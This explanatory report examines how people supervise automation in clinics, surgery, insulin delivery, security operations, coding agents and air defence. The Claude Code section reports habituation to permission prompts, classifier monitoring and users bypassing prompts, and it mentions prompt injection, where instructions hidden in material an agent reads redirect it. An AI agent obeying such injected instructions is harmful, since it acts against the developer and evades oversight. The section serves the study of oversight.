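In early 2025, Penda randomly gave about half of its clinical officers access to the tool. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to 106 officers in 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The error rates below are approximate and derived from the reductions the researchers report for the main study period.

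| Type of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

The physicians rated records rather than the care itself, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more down. A clinician might therefore appear to make fewer errors in taking a history because she documented questions she would have asked anyway. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When Penda phoned patients after eight days, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, not a significant difference. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

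The physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the final treatment check was green, compared with 68% where it was red. For diagnosis, the figures were 21% and 46%. The colours were informative, but a clinician who took a green treatment check to mean that her treatment plan was right would be wrong about a third of the time, at least by the panel's standards.

Showing clinicians the alerts was not enough to get them to act. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the visit was still red when the software last checked it. The software also checked the work of officers without the tool but didn't show them the results, so Penda could compare the two groups. At first the share was 35–40% in both. Penda then improved the software, appointed colleagues to coach the officers, and showed each officer how her rate compared with everyone else's.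 The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

The software's reliability and the pressure to respond changed, but the officers' formal authority did not. The pressure seems to have worked, since the tool reduced errors less in the first month than later. But an officer who correctly ignores a mistaken red alert raises her rate of ignored alerts, which makes her look worse. A clinic that rewards low rates should therefore check how many alerts are wrong.

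#### A trial with patients' outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the tool helps patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

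Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients whose officers had the tool and 24 whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic because the tool can only help when a clinician makes a mistake and then corrects it.

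Officers with the tool did write better records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to rate these officers' diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI provided computing credits and technical guidance for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

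The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' response justified in 284 cases.

If the experts were right, much sound advice went unused because the decision was left to the clinician. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial used no extra incentives to make officers follow alerts. But the officers may have known things that were not in the record, such as whether a patient could afford a test. The review doesn't show whether clinicians considered an alert before rejecting it or clicked it away to get to the next patient.

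### Skills after months of assistance

The officers may have learned from AI Consult. In the 2025 rollout, the share of visits in which at least one part was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues think the officers learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool could flag them. They may also have learned what to type to avoid an alert. Either way, officers can only learn from the tool like this if they do the work before it checks it.

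Assistance during the work could have the opposite effect. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can highlight suspected growths on the video during the search. According to a media release on Scimex, numerous trials have shown that AI assistance increases the detection of adenomas. The question is how well endoscopists search without the software once they are used to it.

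*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI software. Among the 1,443 patients, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those examined before the introduction and 22.4% of those examined after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network). Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told *Fortune* that he was surprised and speculated that overreliance on AI explained part of the decline (Rogelberg, 2025).

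#### Why the cause remains uncertain

The study was observational, so the researchers did not decide who would use AI or when. Its most serious weakness is that the patients examined without AI after the software was introduced may have been less likely to have adenomas than those examined before, because some patients were now examined with it. Suppose endoscopists always find adenomas in 80% of the patients who have them. If 35.5% of the patients examined without AI had adenomas before the introduction and 28% after it, the detection rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with no loss of skill.

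After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds of detection. But statistical adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded. Other changes, such as a heavier workload or new staff, might also have occurred at about the same time. Without similar centres that never adopted AI, nobody can tell whether detection would have fallen anyway. The researchers stress these limits.

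Even if AI did cause the decline, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. After months with software that highlights growths, an endoscopist might search less carefully on days without it, perhaps without noticing. A reminder might fix this lapse in attention, whereas an endoscopist who has become worse at recognising adenomas needs practice. Detection rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, though three months seems a short time to lose an ability that takes years to acquire.

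Nobody appears to have directly replicated the Polish result yet, and some evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study of computer-aided detection by Okumura and colleagues, calls the findings reassuring about skills. Budzyń and colleagues also acknowledge that working with AI could train clinicians as well as deskill them.

A randomised trial could settle more of this. Researchers would assign some endoscopists to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI on the same recorded examinations, so that differences between patients would not affect the comparison. Each recording would contain a known number of adenomas. Reminding half of each group to search carefully would help show whether any difference between the groups came from attention or skill. Until then, the Polish study gives hospitals a good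 reason to monitor unaided performance, but not much reason to give up a tool that helps find adenomas.

### Robots that operate on patients

An endoscopist still decides which growths to remove and removes them herself. Some surgical machines now do the cutting, although far fewer than the term "robotic surgery" implies. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) describes the scale as follows:

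| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Provides more dexterous instruments | Keeps complete control |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out specific subtasks | Supervises |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Performs entire tasks | Oversees and can intervene |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs complete procedures | Intervenes very little |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs the surgery | Takes no part |

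It reports that 86% of the robots cleared by the FDA are at level 1 and 6% are at level 3. The da Vinci system is at level 1 because the surgeon controls every movement of its instruments from a console. By this measure, most surgeons who use robots still make the decisions and control the movements themselves.

*Surgery 4.0* (2026), by contrast, argues that some machines have long worked at level 4. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In some joint replacements, the surgeon approves a plan and matches it to the patient's anatomy, and a robot then mills the bone to fit the implant.

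The disagreement is largely about what the levels measure. Milling a cavity is only one task in a joint replacement, so it would seem to belong at level 3 on Lee's scale, however little the surgeon does while the robot works. Rating each function separately, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed for automation in general, would be more informative. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, technical guidance for medical equipment already recommends something similar, distinguishing between generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The bone-milling robot scores high on execution, but the surgeon selects the plan.

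A surgeon using a bone-cutting robot has most of her influence before it starts. If she approves a poor plan or matches it wrongly to the patient's bones, the robot will carry out the mistake precisely. She can stop it if she notices a problem in time, but she can't put back the bone it has removed. This is a reason to give her time and good information for checking the plan, rather than relying on her to watch the cutting.

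### Automated insulin and the patient's own agency

With automated insulin delivery, the patient is often the one who supervises the machine, whereas in hospitals someone else usually does. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to replace it for life. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can lower it dangerously. An automated system consists of a glucose sensor, a pump, and an algorithm that uses the sensor's readings to adjust the pump.

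#### What the pump adjusts and what the patient sets

Most commercial systems are hybrids, as *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026) explains. The algorithm adjusts the basal insulin, the steady background supply the body needs even without food. The patient announces each meal, usually by estimating its carbohydrate content, and the system uses this to calculate an extra dose. Patients often estimate badly or forget to announce a meal, which worsens their glucose control after eating. Automating mealtime doses is hard because the sensor can detect a meal only after glucose has started to rise, and insulin from a pump takes a while to work.

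Fully closed-loop systems don't require patients to announce meals. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes one called CamAPS HX. Its algorithm chooses doses using a model of how the body responds to insulin, and calculates the patient's sensitivity to insulin and how long each dose stays active. Patients don't count carbohydrates and no longer choose doses, but they can press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to make the algorithm deliver insulin more or less intensively. Participants in the trial were told not to use these buttons routinely.

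Researchers usually judge these systems by time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L. The results look good, although many of the trials are small:

- In the Pancreas4ALL study, 16 adolescents with type 1 diabetes at a residential camp spent three days each entering exact carbohydrates, giving a rough description of meals, and announcing nothing. *Fully closed-loop systems* reports average times in range between 80% and 83% for all three. The study was too small to rule out differences, and a camp is easier to supervise than ordinary life.
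- *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a crossover trial with 26 adults on dialysis. Their time in range was 52.8% with CamAPS HX and 37.7% with conventional treatment, a difference of more than three and a half hours a day.
- Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomised trials with 786 people. Automated delivery added about 22 percentage points to the time in normal range, or more than five hours a day.

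#### Less control of doses, more freedom in the day

A patient who stops counting carbohydrates gives up what Bennett and colleagues call execution, and with a fully closed loop she also gives up most decisions about individual doses. She has less agency at a single meal but may have more over a week, because she can eat, work or sleep with fewer interruptions and still reach the glucose levels she wants. Most participants in the dialysis trial reported spending less time managing their diabetes and said they would recommend the system.

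Time saved is evidence of freedom only if patients wanted to spend it on something else, which seems likely with a task that never ends. But some patients may value making the decisions themselves. A person who knows that a long run always lowers her glucose may be annoyed by an algorithm that reacts only after the sensor detects the drop. Whether the time saved is worth giving up those decisions depends on what she cares about, not only on her time in range. Some people might reasonably accept slightly worse glucose control to avoid ever having to announce a meal, while others might choose the opposite. Letting patients make that choice, and change their minds later, would do more for their autonomy than assigning everybody the system with the best average results.

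If a system calculates insulin sensitivity and the duration of each dose, the clinician has fewer settings to choose. She and her patient both make fewer decisions about insulin, but only the patient gains free time each day. Requiring the clinician to approve every change would protect her control but probably make the patient's life worse, because the pump adjusts doses far more often than any clinic could respond.

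Bainbridge's argument still applies when the automation stops. In the dialysis trial, one participant had a severe episode of low glucose during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running. The episode shows that patients need a way to manage without the algorithm, even if they rarely use it, though a single case can't show that lack of practice was to blame. Adults who switch to a fully closed loop after years of counting carbohydrates can fall back on old skills, but a teenager who starts with one may never have learned them.

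Patients have much less say over the other systems. Participants in the Kenyan trial learned before they consented that clinicians would have help from an AI tool, but they did not know whether their own clinical officer was using it. Both groups reported the same satisfaction, which is encouraging for Penda, but patients never saw the tool's alerts and so could not ask why a clinician had ignored one.

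## Users and analysts working with automated computer security

Computer users have to answer security alerts themselves, unlike the patients at Penda's clinics, who never saw the software's alerts. They usually have no training and are in the middle of something else when they must decide whether to trust a website or let a program connect to the internet. Security analysts handle alerts all day as their job. Designers of security tools for either group have to choose which decisions to automate and which to leave to a person.

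### Asking users or deciding for them

*Security Automation Considered Harmful?* (Edwards, Poole and Stoll, 2007) defines security automation as any technology that effectively takes security decisions away from the user, and classifies it by how rigid its policy is. Programmers write a fixed policy into the software, as with a private network that refuses every connection without the right key. With a customisable policy, an administrator or user sets rules that the software then applies automatically. Most home firewalls, which control which programs may use the network, work this way. A dynamic policy keeps changing, as when a spam filter adapts to each user's mail.

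There is a good case for automating computer security. Most people don't turn on a computer to manage its security, so they have little reason to learn how. Their mistakes also put others at risk, because criminals can use an infected computer to attack other computers.

A fixed policy works well when the right decision hardly varies, as with blocking a known malicious program, but fails when the decision depends on something its author could not foresee. An administrator can predict which connections an email program needs, but not which unfamiliar online shop a user will have good reason to trust. Edwards and colleagues also describe a collaborative writing tool that gave people access according to their roles. The roles changed so often that updating them took more effort than the access control was worth.

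Not every such case is a reason to ask users. Gaw and colleagues studied an organisation where staff sometimes left emails unencrypted because they feared seeming paranoid to co-workers. Edwards and colleagues concede that automatic, invisible encryption might have prevented this worry.

Sometimes the person who sets a policy wants something the user does not. A Canadian telecommunications company blocked its subscribers from visiting the website of the telecommunications workers' union. The block worked as the company intended, so greater accuracy would not have given the subscribers any more say.

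When the software cannot decide a case, it can either prompt the user or carry on as normal. A firewall prompt typically names a program, a numerical address and a port number, and most users cannot tell from these what they risk by agreeing. Because the software has handled all the easy decisions, they have had no practice for the hard ones. Bainbridge made this argument about operators, and it also applies to users, who never asked to be operators. If the software carries on, users may never find out about a mistake, so it matters whether they can undo it. Many people would turn off a spam filter that permanently deleted one important message, but they can retrieve a message from a junk folder.

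Edwards and colleagues propose linking each security question to what the user was doing. For example, a music program might tell the user that she is connecting to an unfamiliar shop and ask whether the shop is legitimate, instead of naming a port. She has some chance of answering that question. The idea does not help with background connections that no user action caused, and the paper does not test it.

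### Why people stop reading warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. A user who has closed the same warning fifty times without harm starts to close it before reading it. She may not notice the change, since she still sees a box and clicks a button.

Ignoring security warnings can be rational. *Intentionality and agency in security* (Krol, Llewellyn-Jones and colleagues, 2018) cites Herley's argument that most certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm a website's identity, are false alarms. Suppose one warning in 10,000 is genuine and reading each one properly takes ten seconds. A user would then spend about 28 hours reading warnings for every genuine threat. Unless the threat would harm her more than losing those 28 hours, she is better off ignoring the warnings. This calculation leaves out any harm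 to other people. Adding warnings can also make a system less safe, because each additional false alarm makes the rest less worth reading.

Krol and colleagues think software companies also display warnings to avoid liability. A user who clicks through a warning finds it harder to hold the company responsible for any damage that follows. The warning shifts the blame to her, even if it contained no information that would have helped her choose differently.

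### How much a user should have to do to log in

Krol and colleagues used Pico, a phone app that replaces a computer's password, to study the choice between asking users and deciding for them. Thirteen people at the University of Cambridge's computer laboratory used it over ten weeks, after a pilot with five. To log in, they had to take out their phone, unlock it, open the app, and then scan a code on the computer's screen or press a button.

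The researchers had assumed that people would want to express their intention explicitly, but many found the procedure excessive. One said it took more effort than a password. A pilot participant wanted the computer to unlock whenever its owner came into the room with the phone. Another participant objected that a thief who took the laptop from a bag in a coffee shop could sit near the owner and use it.

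No fixed setting would suit all of these people, so the next version of the app offered automatic login, login by tapping a notification, and login from inside the app. Krol and colleagues recommend an easy default, with extra steps for people who want them. They acknowledge that some would call this a cop-out, because users may not understand what they are choosing. Their participants were computer scientists, so most users would probably understand less.

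Some steps mainly give users a feeling of control. One pilot participant preferred scanning to pressing the button because the physical action felt more responsive, although both did the same thing. Krol's earlier research on online banking also found that people were attached to security rituals that did not make them safer. Other steps do protect users. Some cars unlock when the key comes near, and thieves have exploited this while the key was in the owner's pocket. Requiring the owner to press a button would make this far less likely to work. Designers can ask whether removing a step would make an attack easier.

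### From alert to response

A security operations centre is a team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Its software records events such as logins and network connections and compares them with rules that describe suspicious activity. When an event matches a rule, the software creates an alert, which an analyst receives as a ticket.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at a large university investigate security alerts. If an alert concerns a suspicious internet address, the analyst looks it up in outside databases of known threats, then searches the logs to find which internal address communicated with it. Another tool shows which device was using that internal address at the time, and a fourth identifies the device's owner. The analyst then closes the ticket as harmless or passes it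 to more experienced staff. If the attack is real, they may disconnect the device or remove malicious software.

Machines detect possible threats, but analysts gather much of the evidence by hand. They spend most of their time on an alert copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small part of it judging whether the alert is real.

An attack can succeed even when the detection works. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts how hackers broke into the US retailer Target in 2013 to steal customers' card data. A new detection tool raised an alarm and staff in Bangalore passed it on, but the security centre in Minneapolis, which had the authority to respond, took no action. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that feature. Most centres are similarly cautious, because an automatic response to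 a false alarm could disrupt the business. Whether the Minneapolis staff were careless not to act depends partly on how many of their other alarms had been false.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which 100 are attacks. The detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of harmless events.

| | Attacks | Harmless events | Total |
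|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alerts | 99 | about 1,000 | about 1,100 |

The probability that an alert is real is

P(attack | alert) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

So only 9% of the alerts are real. The detector is rarely wrong about a harmless event, but there are about 10,000 harmless events for every attack. Judging the alerts by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare attacks are is the base-rate fallacy. Edwards and colleagues cite a 1999 paper in which Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection.

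Examining the alerts at five minutes each would take about 92 hours a day, which is more than eleven analysts could do in eight-hour shifts. A centre with three analysts could examine 288 of them. If it chose these at random, it would find about 26 of the attacks and leave 73 in the queue. If the three analysts tried to examine every alert, they would have about 80 seconds for each.

A detector that caught every attack would hardly help, because it would add only one more real alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, leaving about 200 alerts, half of them real, and about 17 hours of work. But making a given detector stricter normally makes it miss more attacks. The example also treats each attack as a single event, whereas a real intrusion may produce several suspicious events, giving analysts more than one chance to notice it.

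Alarm fatigue is easy to understand when an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 91% of the time. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which gives analysts another reason to close them quickly.

### Correct alarms that nobody needs

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Eighteen thought people had to take part in detecting possible attacks and in the initial analysis. These are the opinions of a small group, so the 99% in the paper's title should not be read as a measured error rate.

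The interviews showed that "false positive" has two meanings. One is what practitioners call a "false alarm", an alarm with no security event behind it. The other is a "benign trigger", a correct alarm about something the organisation has chosen to accept, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system needs. The researchers conclude that most supposed false positives are benign triggers. This may help explain why practitioners in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues did not consider false positives a significant problem.

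A better detector would produce fewer false alarms, but it would not remove benign triggers, because in those cases the alert already describes the machine correctly. The detector lacks information about the organisation, just as the author of a fixed firewall rule lacks information about the user. Staff can write an exception for the old system, but they must remember to remove it when the system is replaced, and until then they may miss a real attack on it.

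### What analysts ask language models to do

Large language models can now do some of the evidence gathering and writing, but most analysts seem reluctant to let them make decisions. In a study summarised by Banstola and colleagues, Singh and colleagues analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts made over ten months. The analysts mainly wanted help interpreting raw technical data and improving their writing. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) adds that they used GPT-4 to interpret commands and scripts but did not treat it as an authority on decisions. The paper also reports that analysts prefer to build trust gradually, by delegating low-risk tasks first.

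Most of the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising information about threats, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Overreliance was a central concern.

Some evidence supports this caution. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues in which fully automatic incident summaries often contained factual errors or left out critical details. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help could save effort and were easier to read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. However, models are improving quickly, and interviews about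 what practitioners want cannot establish what the latest models can do.

#### An AI companion at a university

Banstola and colleagues built an AI agent that investigates alerts. During a 14-month study, two doctoral students worked as analysts in the university's centre and designed the agent around that work. The agent runs the whole sequence of searches and drafts a report, and the analyst decides how to close the ticket. Its tools can only read information, so a failed run wastes an investigation but does not change the centre's systems.

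For the last four months, a group of experienced analysts were free to use the agent if they wished. They reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket, but this figure comes from comparing measured times with analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes.

They attribute the high use mainly to how easily analysts could check the results. The agent presented evidence in the same format as a manual investigation, and later included screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts could also rewrite its instructions to change the order of the searches, when to abandon a line of inquiry, and the layout of the report, so they could influence the investigation as well as the final decision. Analysts who made more of these changes became more comfortable trusting the output, but those who liked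 the agent from the start may have been more willing both to adapt it and to trust it.

The 90% figure, like an override rate, does not show whether analysts checked the work before accepting it. Controlled experiments were not feasible in the centre, so the study could not measure how many errors analysts would have caught.

Most of the centre's analysts were students learning the job. Gathering evidence is tedious, but it may be how beginners learn what normal activity looks like. Only experienced analysts received the companion, so the results do not show how well an analyst who had always used it would judge its reports.

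### Approving an AI agent's actions

An agent with permission to change a live system can do harm before anyone reads its report. Much of the data on how people supervise such agents comes from software development, especially from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it displays a permission prompt and waits for approval before acting.

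According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt partway through a coding session displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

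The decline is consistent with habituation, although the testers who got through many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer who could lose months of work.

Anthropic ran the same commands through an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review to the classifier would have made almost no difference. But the published comparison does not show how often the classifier or the testers stopped harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption.

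Simon Willison, who blogs about software, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. She then has to judge the cases that caused the most trouble, after having had little reason to follow the work.

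#### Interrupting instead of approving

Developers also supervise agents by stopping them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use from late 2025 to early 2026, before the default changed. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also increased. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, pauses with a question or is stopped by the user. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

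Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but an agent that does not wait for approval also does more in each turn, which gives users more to interrupt. In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so preventing harm does not seem to be the usual reason for interrupting. Claude itself classified these reasons, and the data come from one company's product.

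The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. These pauses let users influence the work without watching all of it, but only if they come at the right moment, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may not.

#### Why step-by-step approval fails at volume

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions in an afternoon and a developer needs ten seconds to check each one. She would spend 100 minutes on approvals, with the agent paused during each check. She could save time by approving without reading or by turning the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. If she kept the prompts on and the only dangerous command came near the end of the afternoon, the experiment suggests she would have about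 a one-in-twenty chance of stopping it.

People also appear to supervise agents less as tasks become more complex. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says one likely reason is that complex tasks involve more steps, and another possible reason is that experienced users take on more of these tasks.

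Even a careful reader may not be able to judge an agent's step on its own, because an action such as deleting a folder can be routine or disastrous depending on the agent's goal. Simões-Marques (2026) argues in *From Task to Intentionality Automation* that an agent may make hundreds of decisions before a user sees any result, and can drift from what the user intended. He suggests that users approve the agent's interpretation of its sub-goals before it acts, but reports no test of this.

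Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. This suggests that users read the plans, but it is not evidence that reviewing them prevents harm, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

Developers could also reserve approval for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8% of the actions in its data from other companies' agents. At that rate, the developer would have about five prompts to consider in her afternoon instead of 600, and could spend several minutes on each. But somebody has to define in advance which actions are irreversible and, as with any fixed policy, the right answer may depend on her situation, such as whether she has a backup of the folder.

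## Operators of automated weapons and targeting systems

Every launch by an air-defence crew is irreversible, and the crew may have only seconds to consider it. The crew therefore can't save its attention for a few irreversible actions, as a developer supervising a coding agent can. Soldiers who supervise software that proposes targets for people to attack usually have more time for each decision, but the software can propose targets faster than they can check them.

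### Weapons that engage targets and software that proposes them

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention in either step. A person switches it on, and it attacks when its sensors detect something matching a target profile. The person may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI, and a drone whose remote pilot chooses each target is not autonomous, whatever software it uses.

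*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes three uses for decision-support systems: organising data from many sensors, predicting from past patterns, and recommending what to do. These systems don't fire weapons, so a person still has to order the attack.

Military writers often describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". Operators in the loop must authorise each attack, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's list. Operators on the loop have a limited time to veto an attack that will otherwise go ahead, as at level 6. When operators are off the loop, the weapon finds and attacks targets without them. One weapon can move between these arrangements during a single flight. Loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target, usually need human approval, but Bode cites reports that Ukraine has used some that strike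 without it in the last stage. A weapon is therefore hard to classify without knowing how its users have set it. Tan (2026) goes further in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* and claims that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Bode warns that a person at the end of the process may have no real influence on the decision. She prefers the term "agency" to "control" because it draws attention to everyone who shaped the decision earlier, including those who prepared the data. She also sees agency as distributed between people and machines. This is a fair account of how targeting decisions are made, but it is less helpful for deciding who should answer for them, because an operator can lose influence to a classification program without any other person gaining it.

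### How many seconds are left for judgement

Suppose a missile flies straight towards a base at 1 km per second and the base's radar detects it 60 km away. The missile will arrive in 60 seconds. These figures and the ones in the table are invented.

| Step | Seconds it takes | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The radar detects the missile at 60 km | 0 | 60 |
| The missile covers the last 10 km, where it is too close to destroy safely | 10 | 50 |
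| The interceptor flies out 10 km at 1 km per second | 10 | 40 |
| The system tracks and classifies the missile | 12 | 28 |
| The crew contacts headquarters and gets an answer | 10 | 18 |
| The launcher responds to the order | 3 | 15 |

The crew has 15 seconds for judgement, a quarter of the total time. If the missile flies low and the radar first detects it at 45 km, the crew has no time left for judgement. If it flies at 2 km per second, the steps take 10 seconds longer than the crew has. If four missiles arrive together at the original speed, the crew has less than four seconds to judge each one.

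Skipping the call to headquarters would increase the crew's time for judgement to 25 seconds. But headquarters may be the only place where anyone knows that a friendly aircraft is flying home along that route.

If the crew can't decide in time, a system that needs their approval to fire lets an incoming missile through, and one that fires unless they stop it may kill a friendly pilot.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

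The Patriot is a US air-defence system with a radar, a control station and several launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The criteria, based on how an object was flying, were broad because they covered many such missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew saw what looked like a missile descending towards them. The system also sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture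 of air traffic that might have corrected the mistake.

The crew had about a minute to decide and had the authority to hold fire. The investigators thought the Tornado's flight path would soon have changed and the computer would then probably have reclassified it. But the crew believed they were the target and had little evidence that would have led them to hold fire, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

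On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, reconstructs the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The computers falsely detected a ballistic missile, perhaps because of interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers to be brought to "ready", intending only a preparation that could still be reversed. But the system was in automatic mode, so the order was in effect the decision to fire, and the system fired once the launchers were ready. Operators could have prevented this by leaving the launchers on standby or switching to manual mode.

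In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and destroyed it with a missile. No one was hurt.

In a 2005 report on the system's performance, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, a design intended for heavy missile attacks. In this war, Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But they engaged only nine enemy missiles, so friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven real objects they engaged, or 18%. Security analysts face the same base-rate problem, though their false alarms do much less harm.

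The panel recommended more operator involvement and better displays. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that more involvement would not help without better training. Crews had practised routines instead of learning to judge when the computer might be wrong. His argument is close to Bainbridge's.

### When automatic fire is the better choice

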